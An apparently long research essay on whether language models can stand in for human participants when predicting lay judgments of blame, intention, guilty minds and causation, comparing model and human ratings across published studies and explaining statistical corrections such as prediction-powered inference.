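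Ratings on a scale have an order, which total variation distance disregards. Suppose half of the public gives a defendant 1 for blame and half gives 7. One model always answers 4, and another answers 2 half the time and 6 the other half. Neither model ever gives an answer that people gave, so both have a total variation distance of 1, the maximum. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, measures how far the answers would have to move:

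$$W = \sum_k |F(k) - G(k)|$$

$F(k)$ is the share of people who gave a rating of $k$ or lower, and $G(k)$ is the same share for the model's answers. The distance is 3 points for the model that always answers 4 and 1 point for the divided model. This result makes more sense for blame ratings, because the divided model at least predicts two opposed camps.

Some researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In its usual form, it is infinite if even one person gave an answer that the model never gives, which often happens when the model's answers are compressed. Researchers can compare the result of any measure with the distance between two random halves of the human sample, as Cummins did for correlations.

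### Relations among answers

A model can match the distribution of answers to every question and still get the relationships between answers wrong. Suppose people who think a defendant intended a death want a longer prison sentence than people who think it was an accident. A model could give the right share of "intended" answers and the right spread of sentences but pair them at random. Its answers to each question would pass every test above, but the simulated jurors who saw an accident would be as likely as the others to want twenty years.

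Researchers can check for this by correlating the answers within each condition, separately for people and for the model, or by fitting the same regression to both and comparing the coefficients. In four of the five models that Wu and Dreher tested, for example, hostile motives were less closely tied to judgments of character than in people. Variance compression complicates the comparison, because when nearly all answers are the same, there is little variation to correlate. A weak relation in a model's answers may therefore be another result of low spread.

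### The dispute over a correlation of 0.95

The best-known claim that language models match human moral judgment is based on a correlation. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 short scenarios from five published papers with people's average ratings. The scenarios included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. The researchers first gave the model 16 other scenarios as examples. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's averages. In the one dataset where the researchers could separate people by gender and age, its ratings correlated at more than 0.93 with those of each gender and age group. The researchers also checked whether the model had memorized the scenarios.

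Dillion and colleagues described this as "just one anecdote" and did not propose replacing human participants. They suggested that moral judgments might be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on a few features that are plain in the text, namely an intentional act, resulting damage and a suffering victim. GPT-3.5 did worse when intuitions competed. Unlike people, it didn't condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues also warned that a model tends to reduce many people's opinions to one, so any given model can act as only a single participant.

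A high correlation is easier to get when the scenarios range from assault to rescue. If the human averages have a standard deviation of 2 points across scenarios and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.66, the correlation is 0.95. If the human averages had a standard deviation of only 0.5, errors of the same size would lower the correlation to 0.60. The versions of one blame vignette usually differ much less than assault and rescue do, so the correlation of 0.95 is little evidence that a model can tell those versions apart.

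Matthew Grizzard, who had written one of the five papers that supplied the scenarios, published a reply with colleagues in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. They compared GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o with 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the ratings again correlated highly, but the model ratings differed clearly from the human averages in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. Across the 60 situations, one model used only 9 different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages had 57.

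The count of distinct scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because an average over many people can take almost any value, while a single reply on a whole-number scale can't. A fair comparison would set human averages against averages of many model replies. The tendency to exaggerate is stronger evidence. It means that model scores plotted against human ratings have a slope above 1, and a researcher with some human ratings could correct much of this by rescaling. But rescaling can't separate two situations that the model scores identically, and these are often the situations a vignette experiment is meant to compare.

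Both teams' results can be right, since one concerns the order of the scenarios and the other the ratings themselves. GPT-3.5 could sort a long list of acts roughly from worst to best, but neither study supports using a model's rating to estimate how much blame people would assign in a particular case. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) object to Dillion and colleagues on broader grounds in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, arguing that human subjects are indispensable to moral psychology in several ways.

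### Predicting the results of experiments

The strongest evidence that models can predict effects comes from a study of 70 US survey experiments, which Hewitt and colleagues first described in a working paper. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published the finished study in *Nature* in 2026, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They predicted each effect by giving GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary American respondents and the experiment's text and questions, averaging the simulated answers in each condition, and subtracting one average from another.

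The correlation between predicted and real effects remained high for studies that had not appeared in print or online by the time GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have remembered the results. Open-weight models also did well. The correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies (large experiments that compare many treatments at once), but about as high as those of pooled expert forecasts. Treatments in a megastudy usually aim at the same outcome and may have similar effects, which would make them harder to rank.

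The predicted effects were also systematically too large, by about a factor of two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. He also reports that averages of model and human forecasts were more accurate than either alone, and that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples. Someone predicting another US survey experiment of this kind could reasonably halve the model's predicted effect. These experiments weren't about blame, though, so anyone predicting blame should estimate the factor from blame experiments. In the whistleblower data, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, both released in 2025, predicted roughly twice the actual effect of reporting fraud on judgments of character, while the small Llama model predicted half.

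In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) ran a larger test, with less favorable results. They repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Depending on the model, 73% to 81% of main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions were reproduced. A main effect is the average effect of one detail, such as whether the victim dies. An interaction occurs when one detail changes the effect of another, as when a death adds more blame if the defendant was drunk than if he was sober. Legal questions are often about interactions, because lawyers want to know whether a fact matters in the circumstances of their case.

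Interactions are harder to measure in people too. In an experiment with four equal groups, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, so a researcher needs four times as many people to measure it as precisely. Some published interactions are therefore probably flukes, and a model's failure to reproduce those is not an error. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) suggests this as a possible explanation for a similar pattern in media research, where simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects but only 6 of 22 interactions.

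The most damaging result in Cui and colleagues' study is that the models produced a significant effect in 68% to 83% of the experiments in which people had shown none. This was about as often as they produced one when people had shown a significant effect. Some of the human studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, but someone who gets a significant result from a simulated experiment still learns very little about whether people will show the effect.

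Low spread in the models' answers helps explain this. The models' effects were two to three times as large as people's on the Fisher *z* scale, which, like Cohen's *d*, depends on the spread within each condition. Li Ning, who led the project, says in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* that repeated calls to essentially the same model produce larger differences between groups and smaller ones within them. Both make statistical significance easier to reach. The team also added explanations to the materials when a model misunderstood them, so the success rates come from a set-up adapted to the models.

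The models did worst on experiments about race, gender and ethics. Li says they tended to choose ethically safe answers even when the prompt told them to disregard social norms. This suggests they may predict blame poorly, because people often assign blame for reasons they would be embarrassed to defend.

Larger models have generally done better. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters failed on six of nine experiments in operations management, while a 72-billion-parameter model of the same family reproduced seven of the nine. Training a model on the results of experiments can also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual answers from 210 experiments. On studies outside the training data, their best model's answers were 36% closer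 to the human distributions. However, such training leaves fewer studies for testing. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) trains on 63 of the studies that Cui and colleagues collected, so only the remaining ones can provide a fair test of that model.

### Correcting many model ratings with a few human ones

Researchers often show that a model matches people in one experiment, then use the model alone in a related experiment. Hullman and colleagues call this "validate-then-simulate" and argue that it can't rule out systematic error in the new experiment. They accept simulations for exploratory work, such as finding confusing questions before real participants see them. For conclusions about people, they recommend combining the model's answers with new human answers.

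The best known of these is prediction-powered inference. The researcher has a model rate many vignettes and collects human ratings for a small random sample of the same kind of vignette, which the model rates as well. The small sample shows how far the model is off on average, and the researcher adds that correction to the model's average on the large set:

$$\hat\theta = \bar f_N + \overline{(Y - f)}_n$$

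Here $\bar f_N$ is the model's average over $N$ vignettes, and the second term is the average of the human rating $Y$ minus the model's rating $f$ over $n$ other vignettes. If the two sets are independent, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{SD_f^2}{N} + \frac{SD_{Y-f}^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a model rates the blame in 1,000 vignettes at 5.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. On 50 others that people have also rated, the human ratings are 0.6 points lower than the model's on average, and this gap has a standard deviation of 0.9. The corrected estimate is 5.2 − 0.6 = 4.6. Its standard error is

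$$\sqrt{\frac{1.4^2}{1000} + \frac{0.9^2}{50}} = \sqrt{0.0020 + 0.0162} \approx 0.13$$

If the 50 human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, using them alone gives a standard error of $1.5/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.21$. To get down to 0.13 without the model, the researcher would need people to rate about 124 vignettes.

Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 50 human-rated vignettes. Increasing the number of vignettes rated by the model from 1,000 to a million would only lower the standard error from 0.135 to 0.127. Improving the estimate much further would require more human ratings.

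The example is also optimistic, because its figures imply a correlation of 0.81 between human and model ratings across vignettes. That might be realistic if each human rating is an average over many people, but one person's rating is much noisier. In the blog post *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman writes that existing applications to human-subjects data have increased the effective sample size by at most about 15%. At that rate, 50 human-rated vignettes would give an effective sample size of 57 or 58 instead of 124. With unlimited model ratings, a 15% gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36.

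If the correlation is very low, the basic method is worse than ignoring the model. With a correlation of 0.2 and the same standard deviations for human and model ratings, the gap has a standard deviation of 1.8 and the standard error rises to 0.26. A tuned version avoids this by multiplying every model rating by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \lambda \bar f_N + \overline{(Y - \lambda f)}_n$$

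A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human ratings. The researcher estimates the best weight from the vignettes that both people and the model have rated. When the correlation is 0.2, the best weight is about 0.2 and the standard error returns to 0.21, so including the model's ratings makes the estimate almost no more precise, but no less precise either.

### When the correction fails

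The method works even if the model makes large errors, provided the human-rated vignettes are a random sample of the kind the researcher wants to know about, or a sample whose selection the researcher can adjust for. Suppose the researcher takes the 50 human ratings from famous published experiments that the model has memorized. The average gap on those might be −0.1 although it is −0.6 on new cases, and the estimate would be 5.1 instead of 4.6. The standard error wouldn't reveal this bias. It would probably shrink, because a model makes smaller and more uniform errors on results it has memorized.

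The raters must also represent the population of interest. The model, prompt and settings must be the same for both sets of vignettes, since an update by the provider could change the gap. The standard error above assumes that the 50 ratings are independent. If ten people rated five vignettes each, one unusually harsh rater would affect five ratings, so the researcher would need a formula that allows for this.

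Subtracting a model's average error from its ratings does not correct its estimate of an effect. Suppose people assign 5.0 for blame when the victim is a child and 4.5 when the victim is an adult, while the model assigns 5.9 and 4.8. The model is 0.6 too high on average, and subtracting 0.6 from each rating corrects the overall average. But the model's estimate of the effect of the victim's age is still 1.1 points, when it should be 0.5. Hullman makes the more general point that even a model with a small average error can give misleading effects if its errors are related to the feature under study. This could easily happen if the model is more accurate for cases that resemble its training data.

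Researchers can solve this by collecting human ratings in both conditions and correcting each average separately. With 50 human-rated and 1,000 model-rated vignettes per condition, and the standard deviations from the earlier example, the standard error of the effect is about 0.19. An estimated effect of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several such estimators improve precision, including some that tune the weight separately for each condition. Their software helps researchers choose an estimator and divide a budget between human participants and model predictions.

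A researcher can use the same approach to estimate how divided people are, for example by estimating the share who would give a 6 or 7. The researcher replaces each human rating with 1 if it is 6 or 7 and with 0 otherwise, replaces each model rating with the model's predicted probability of a 6 or 7, and proceeds as before.

Correcting for the average error doesn't make a model reliable on a single case. In the example, subtracting 0.6 from the model's rating removes the average error, but the gap between the model's and people's ratings still varies across vignettes with a standard deviation of 0.9. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about a third of the corrected ratings will miss the human rating by more than 0.9 points, and one in twenty will miss by about 1.8 or more. A lawyer with a single case would learn more by asking 50 people about it than by correcting a model with 50 ratings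 of other cases.

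## Intention, motive and guilty minds

Whether a defendant meant to cause a harm often decides which crime he committed, but ordinary people do not use the word "intentionally" as legal definitions would suggest. The best-known evidence is an experiment published in 2003 by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. He gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants profit. He starts the programme, and it harms or helps the environment as predicted.

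Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the help said he helped it intentionally. People were also much more willing to blame him for the harm than to praise him for the help.

The chairman's state of mind seems to be the same in both stories, since he foresees the side effect and is indifferent to it. Under the Model Penal Code, he acts knowingly but not purposely in both. The Code defines "intentionally" as "purposely", so a model that applied it would judge that he did not bring about the side effect intentionally in either story.

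### Bias or ordinary meaning

Knobe argues that moral assessment is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action, so people who call the harm intentional are using the word correctly by their own standards. Other philosophers and psychologists think the concept has nothing to do with morality, and that disapproval of the chairman distorts how people apply it. A pragmatic explanation is that people privately think the harm was unintentional but avoid saying so because that would sound like an excuse.

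The pragmatic explanation is the easiest to test, because it predicts that the effect will disappear once people can condemn the chairman in some other way. In 2021 Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood gave people the statement that the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally, but did so knowingly and deserves blame. People tended to agree, which seemed to confirm the prediction. In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler asked 67 people to rank this statement against three alternatives. Only 21% ranked it first, while 52% preferred the version in which the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and deserves blame. In another experiment, 54 people rated the chairman's responsibility first and his intention second. Although they had already had a chance to condemn him, nobody who held him responsible then denied that he acted intentionally.

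These results count against the pragmatic explanation but don't decide between the other two. When 50 people rated all the statements side by side, half agreed both that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and that he didn't, as long as each statement also blamed him. To explain this, Sytsma and colleagues suggest that "intentionally" may have two senses. In the wide sense, it is enough to do something knowingly and be to blame for it. In the narrow sense, a person must want the result or choose it as a means to something else. This idea fits an earlier study by Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski, in which people who called the harm intentional tended to mention what the chairman knew, and people who disagreed tended to mention what he was trying to achieve.

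A researcher can predict people's answers without settling this dispute, but the dispute affects how far the predictions apply. If the word has two senses, a judge might remove the effect by defining the narrow one for the jury, but if disapproval distorts people's judgment, the effect might survive the definition. A model that predicts answers to Knobe's question may therefore mispredict answers from jurors who have heard instructions. The paired statements would be a harder test than the original story, because a model that treats them as contradictory will accept one and reject the other, which half of the people did not do.

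### How models answer, and how people really do

Almeida and colleagues gave the two stories to their four models from 2023, with about 50 runs for each story. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 answered "intentional" in every valid run about the harm and in none about the help. Cramér's *V* runs from 0 (the answer is unrelated to the story) to 1 (the story fully determines the answer). It was 1 for these three models and 0.39 for Llama 2. Knobe's percentages give a *V* of about 0.59 if his two groups were the same size.

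A model can also exaggerate one effect and understate another on the same pair of stories. Claude 2.1 separated the two stories completely on intention, but its ratings of blame and praise differed less than people's did. The other three models gave the chairman more blame for the harm and more praise for the help than people did.

Compared with Knobe's figures, the three uniform models overstate the gap between the stories by 41 percentage points (100 instead of 59). *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) provides a better human benchmark, from a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany who were given slightly shortened German versions of the stories. In that study, 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional. That is a gap of 83 points, which the models overstate by 17.

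The German gap is larger than in nearly all earlier studies, most of which had far fewer participants and none of which used a random sample. Country, language and wording also differ between the studies, so the German figures may not apply to American jurors. But they do show that a model can seem to exaggerate the gap partly because the human benchmark is poor.

The models' answers are still too uniform. If each of 50 runs had a 90.5% chance of producing "intentional", all 50 would agree less than 1% of the time. The missing minority matters when simulating a jury. Twelve people picked at random from the German population would include at least one who thinks the harm unintentional about 70% of the time, while twelve runs of GPT-4 would probably include none. All four models got the direction of the effect right on this story, so a model is more likely to fail by producing no dissenting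 answers than by getting the direction wrong.

Schmidt-Petri and colleagues also found that, with other characteristics held constant, the gap between the stories was about 20 points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among native Germans, and about 11 points larger among managers than among other people. Their statistical model predicts that 97% of native women who are managers and have no religious affiliation will call the harm intentional, and that 1% will call the help intentional. For religious men who are first-generation immigrants with young children, the figures are 71% and 43%.

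These analyses were exploratory, and some of the groups were very small. Respondents' characteristics added almost nothing to the statistical model's accuracy, because the story alone explained most of the answers. A persona prompt can therefore do little to improve the average prediction. It could still be useful if it helped a researcher identify which people are likely to dissent. The German data offer a way to check this, since a model should show a wider gap when told it is a manager and a narrower one when told it is a recent immigrant.

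In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh wrote eight stories with harmful side effects and eight with helpful ones, gave each to 26 Iranian university students, and found the usual asymmetry in none of them. Groups of 26 are small but large enough to detect a gap of 60 or 80 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The new stories, the language or the students' understanding of intention could explain the result. The statistical tests are also hard to interpret because they treat the harm and help stories separately, while the effect is a difference between them. The study is a reason to test a model on several stories, and on human data from the country in question, before trusting it to predict judgments about side effects in general.

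### Where the effect arises in a model

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tests whether the side-effect effect comes from pretraining or from fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to answer questions helpfully. The study used 80 short stories, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. Each model rated each story 283 times, scoring how intentional the side effect was from 0 to 10. The table shows the average rating for bad side effects minus the average for good ones.

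| Model | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of the stories, and the gap in their ratings was 3.15. After fine-tuning, two of the models showed about half that gap, and the largest showed nearly twice as much.

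The researchers then examined the internal activity of the first three models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The activations for bad and good side effects differed most in the middle-to-late layers of the fine-tuned models, but hardly differed in any layer of the pretrained versions.

To test whether this difference causes the effect, the researchers ran each story through both versions of a model. They replaced the fine-tuned version's activations at one layer with the pretrained version's, let the fine-tuned version finish, and repeated this for every layer. At the most effective layer, the gap fell to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. Average scores on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. However, Mistral's score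 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 56% to 46%, and gains on two other tests offset this in its average.

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the bias and that a few layers encode it, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. A layer's activations carry the results of all the layers before it, so the altered model is in effect the pretrained model up to that layer and the fine-tuned model afterwards. A gap of zero therefore shows that the later fine-tuned layers can't produce the effect without the earlier ones, not that a single layer contains it.

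The gaps may also have been small before fine-tuning because pretrained models continue text and often handle requests for ratings badly. These models gave both kinds of story average ratings near the middle of the scale, between 3.5 and 5.6. They may have learned the human pattern from their training text but been unable to express it until fine-tuning taught them to answer questions.

On either explanation, the size of the effect in a chatbot depends on how its developer fine-tuned it. An update could therefore change a model's predictions about intention even if nobody meant to change them. Removing the effect might be desirable in a model that gives advice, if the effect is a bias, but it would make a model worse at predicting lay judgments, because people would still show the effect.

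### Motives

A person's motive is the reason behind what they meant to do. People can agree that an act was intentional and admirable but disagree about why the person did it. Wu and Dreher's whistleblower study tested models on this with the story of Dr Bauer, who either reports a colleague's fraudulent billing or keeps silent.

Besides rating Bauer's character, people and models rated four possible motives on a six-point scale: duty, a wish to help others, self-interest and hostility toward the colleague. The table shows how much each average rating changed when Bauer reported the fraud instead of keeping silent. The human figures come from 125 people.

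| Rating | People | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character | +1.23 | +2.61 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.93 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +0.62 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +3.52 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.38 | −0.15 | +0.49 | −0.20 | +0.26 |

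Like people, all five models rated Bauer's character and sense of duty higher when Bauer reported the fraud. The models also rated Bauer's wish to help others higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, whereas people's ratings did not change. The 95% confidence interval for the change in people's ratings runs from −0.50 to 0.48, so even the smallest change in a model's ratings lies outside it. People also rated Bauer's hostility toward the colleague higher when Bauer reported the fraud, whereas three of the models rated it lower.

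Rescaling can correct a model that exaggerates an effect, but it can't correct these errors. Only a factor near zero would turn +3.52 into −0.01, and it would nearly erase every other effect too. The models treated someone who does the right thing as having kind reasons, while people's ratings allowed that such a person might also want revenge.

The motive ratings also predicted judgments of character less well. Among people, each extra point of hostility went with a character rating about 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. In the four models that differed most from people, the figure ranged from 0.07 points lower to 0.01 higher.

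A second comparison suggests that the models miss context as well. Another 742 people, who read that they had heard about the events some time later, rated duty in Bauer's actions 0.34 points lower than the first group did. When Wu and Dreher gave the models the same framing and a matching mix of ages, the models' duty ratings changed by at most 0.07 points. The two human groups also differed in age and recruitment, so the framing may not explain the difference between them, but the models' prompts included both the framing and the ages.

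The study covers one story, and its models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may give more suspicious answers about whistleblowers. Still, a researcher who asked only about character would miss the error, because the models ranked the four versions on character in roughly the same order as people did. A lawyer who uses simulated jurors to prepare an informant's testimony should therefore ask them why the informant came forward, and check the answers with real people. Otherwise the lawyer may be unprepared for jurors who believe the informant but suspect a grudge.

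### Sorting purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Someone who calls the chairman's harm intentional is, in legal terms, treating knowledge like purpose. Jurors must distinguish such states of mind when the charge depends on them, as it often does in homicide cases. In *Sorting Guilty Minds*, Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) tested whether people can do this. They wrote 150 three-sentence stories about a man called John, covering 30 situations in five versions each. The versions differed only in the second sentence, which conveyed one of the Code's four guilty states of mind or none. In one situation, John leaves wooden planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. In the reckless version, he is aware of a substantial risk that someone will be hurt but wants to get on with his carpentry.

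In the sorting test, 201 American adults each read 30 stories, one from each situation. Legal definitions appeared beside each story, and participants chose the one they thought matched John's state of mind. The accuracy figures below for this test come from *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014). The stories used five different phrases for each state of mind, and the table paraphrases one of the five.

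| State of mind | How a story might convey it | People who chose the right definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | John wants the harm to happen | 78% |
| Knowledge | He is almost positive that it will happen | 50% |
| Recklessness | He knows there is a good chance of it and acts anyway | 40% |
| Negligence | He isn't paying attention | 48% |
| No guilty state of mind | He makes an honest mistake | 88% |

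The five figures average 61%, compared with 20% for guessing and 84% for nine professors of criminal law who sorted all 150 stories. Some of the confusion may come from small differences in wording. One reckless version described the harm as very likely, and one knowing version described it as almost certain.

Ginther and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people, changing both the definitions and the phrases. For example, they removed "consciously disregards" from the definition of recklessness, because someone who knows that harm will follow also disregards a risk. The new wording helped people recognise recklessness, but they still found recklessness and knowledge much harder to identify than the other mental states.

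Better sorting did not change how people punished. In both sets of experiments, people punished purposeful harm most, then knowing and reckless harm alike, then negligence, and blameless accidents least. In the original experiments, even people who sorted more than three quarters of the stories correctly punished knowing and reckless harm alike, so confusion can't be the whole explanation. Many people may see no moral difference between the two. But Paul Robinson and John Darley found in the 1990s that people assign more liability for knowledge than for recklessness, so the result may depend on the stories.

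Other research suggests that when lay people misjudge someone's state of mind, they tend to choose a more serious one. In a 2012 study by Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and Darley, an employer sends a worker to do an emergency repair and the worker is electrocuted. Among people who read the reckless version, 35% said that the employer acted intentionally, even when he had put the chance of electrocution at only 3%. *The Misjudgment of Criminal Responsibility* likewise reports that mock jurors chose the most culpable state of mind surprisingly often.

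Nobody appears to have published a test of language models on the 150 stories, though Shen and colleagues have made the full texts available. Such a test would be simple to run, but a researcher could easily misread the result. A model that labelled every reckless story "reckless" would get a perfect legal score on those stories but disagree with 60% of the public. To test whether a model predicts lay judgments, the researcher should compare how often the model and people choose each label, including the wrong ones. The model would fail if it made fewer mistakes than people do, or different ones.

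The researcher should also ask for punishments in separate runs. A model that assigns harsher punishments for knowledge than for recklessness matches the Code's ranking but not the judgments of the people in these experiments.

The stories have another weakness as a test for models because their wording closely resembles the definitions. A model could match "aware of a substantial risk" to the definition of recklessness without working out anything about John. Jurors at a trial are rarely told a defendant's thoughts this directly and have to infer them from what he did and said. A harder version would replace the phrase with evidence, such as a text message in which John jokes that someone is going to hit those planks.

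### Accidents and failed attempts

An accident involves harm without a guilty state of mind, and a failed attempt is the reverse. In Cushman's welding story, Jenny may burn her partner's hand without expecting to, or try to burn it and fail. Her beliefs affected people's judgments more than the burn did, which implies that people find the attempt much more wrong than the accident.

The stories about John show the same pattern for accidents. He received the least punishment in the versions where he was blameless, even though the harm, in some cases a death, was exactly the same as in the versions where he acted on purpose. The stories provide less evidence about attempts, because the result John aims at always happens. The closest equivalent is a story in which he throws a rock that hits a neighbour's window but bounces off the tough glass.

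A model can look accurate on such cases while ignoring whether harm occurred. Suppose people's average punishment ratings are 6 for a deliberate harm, 5 for a failed attempt, 2.5 for an accident and 1 when there is neither harm nor intent to harm. A model that answers 6.5, 6.5, 1 and 1 has a correlation of 0.95 with them. Its failure shows only when we compare cases that differ in outcome alone. Harm raises people's ratings by 1 point when the person intended it and by 1.5 points when he did not, but it has no effect on the model's ratings.

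*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found the opposite failure in models, which gave too much weight to what a person knew. The study describes a patient whose behaviour raised the risk of kidney failure. In one version, the patient knew about the risk. In another, the patient didn't know but could easily have found out, as most people in the community had. In the third, neither the patient nor most people nearby knew, and the information was hard to get. These versions roughly parallel recklessness, negligence and blamelessness.

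People's answers to four questions on a seven-point scale barely changed across the three versions, but the models' answers did change. So did the models' decisions about care. Models that did not reason before answering favoured another patient 37.4% of the time when this patient had known about the risk, and 12.6% of the time when this patient had no easy way to know. If the same tendency held in criminal cases, a model would overestimate how much it helps a defendant to show that he couldn't have known. That is uncertain, because risking one's own health is different from harming someone else, and people did distinguish between John's carelessness and his honest mistakes.

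## Causation

Jurors who agree about what a defendant was thinking may still disagree about whether the defendant caused the harm. Nie and colleagues give an example in which a merry-go-round horse can support only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy climbs on too, against the rules, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. People tend to say that Billy caused the horse to break.

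Lawyers usually start with the "but-for" test, under which an event is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Both children pass this test, because the horse would have held either of them alone. People still tend to pick the child who broke a rule as the cause, which is an example of causal selection. They also tend to pick unusual events over ordinary ones, actions over failures to act, and later events over earlier ones.

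### Why people pick the rule-breaker

One explanation is that people want to blame Billy, and calling him the cause is a way to do it. Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe proposed another in 2017, the counterfactual account. On this account, people judge causes by imagining how things could have gone differently, and they most readily imagine a rule-breaker obeying the rule. If Billy had stayed off the horse, it would not have broken, so his climbing on seems to be the cause.

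The two explanations make different predictions about cases in which either event would have been enough. In one of the 2017 stories, which Almeida and colleagues reprint, a boss tells Suzy to be in a room at 9am and tells Billy to stay away. Both turn up, and a motion detector goes off. If the detector reacts only to two people, people rate Billy as more of a cause than when he has permission to be there, as both explanations predict. If one person is enough to set it off, the blame account predicts that Billy's rating will still rise. The counterfactual account predicts that it will fall, because the detector would have gone off even if Billy had obeyed, and people do rate him lower.

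In a simplified version with invented numbers, a reader imagines Billy absent half the time when he has permission and 80% of the time when he doesn't. When the reader imagines Billy absent, Suzy is still in the room, and the scenario counts toward Billy being a cause if the detector stays silent. When the reader imagines Billy present, Suzy has a 50% chance of being there, and the scenario counts if the detector goes off.

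- If the detector needs two people, Billy scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 with permission and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 without it.
- If one person is enough, only the scenarios with Billy count, so his score is 0.50 with permission and 0.20 without it.

Blame alone can't easily explain the fall, since Billy is equally at fault however the detector works. In court, evidence of a broken rule could therefore make causation easier for the prosecution to prove when the harm depended on the defendant's act, but harder when the harm would have happened anyway.

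### How four models rated the same cases

Almeida and colleagues gave their four models from 2023 four stories of this kind. Each story had four versions, depending on whether someone broke a rule and whether the outcome needed both people, which made 16 conditions. When both people were necessary, all four models rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause, although Claude 2.1's effect could have been due to chance. The table shows how closely each model's average ratings followed people's across all 16 conditions. It also shows how breaking a rule changed each model's ratings when one person was enough, a case in which people rate the rule-breaker as less of a cause.

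| Model | Correlation with people | Effect of breaking a rule when one person is enough (Cohen's *d*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.68 | +1.20 |
| Llama 2 | 0.40 | −0.33 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.24 | +0.71 |
| Claude 2.1 | −0.01 | −0.48 |

GPT-4 had the highest correlation, but it and Gemini Pro got the direction of this effect wrong. Both rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause in either kind of case, perhaps because they treated "caused" as meaning "was to blame for". They may also have given too little weight to the fact that one person was enough to cause the harm. Llama 2 and Claude 2.1 got the direction right, but their effects were small enough to be due to chance. The correlations are also imprecise, because there were only about six answers per condition. Even so, a researcher who chose GPT-4 for its correlation would have given a lawyer the opposite of the correct prediction for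 cases where the harm would have happened anyway.

GPT-4 also answered "4" in every story when nobody broke a rule. People's ratings in those conditions had a standard deviation of about 2 points.

### Agreement across 206 stories

For MoCa, Nie and colleagues collected a much wider range of stories from 24 cognitive science papers. People judged whether someone or something caused an outcome in 144 of the stories, and whether an act was morally permissible in the other 62. The researchers labelled a story "yes" if more than 60% of its 25 human answers were yes, "no" if fewer than 40% were, and "ambiguous" otherwise. They sorted the models' answers into the same three groups.

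GPT-4 did best, matching the human label on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones. This was only somewhat better than always answering "no" on the causal stories, which would have matched 35%, and worse than always answering "ambiguous" on the moral ones, which would have matched 47%.

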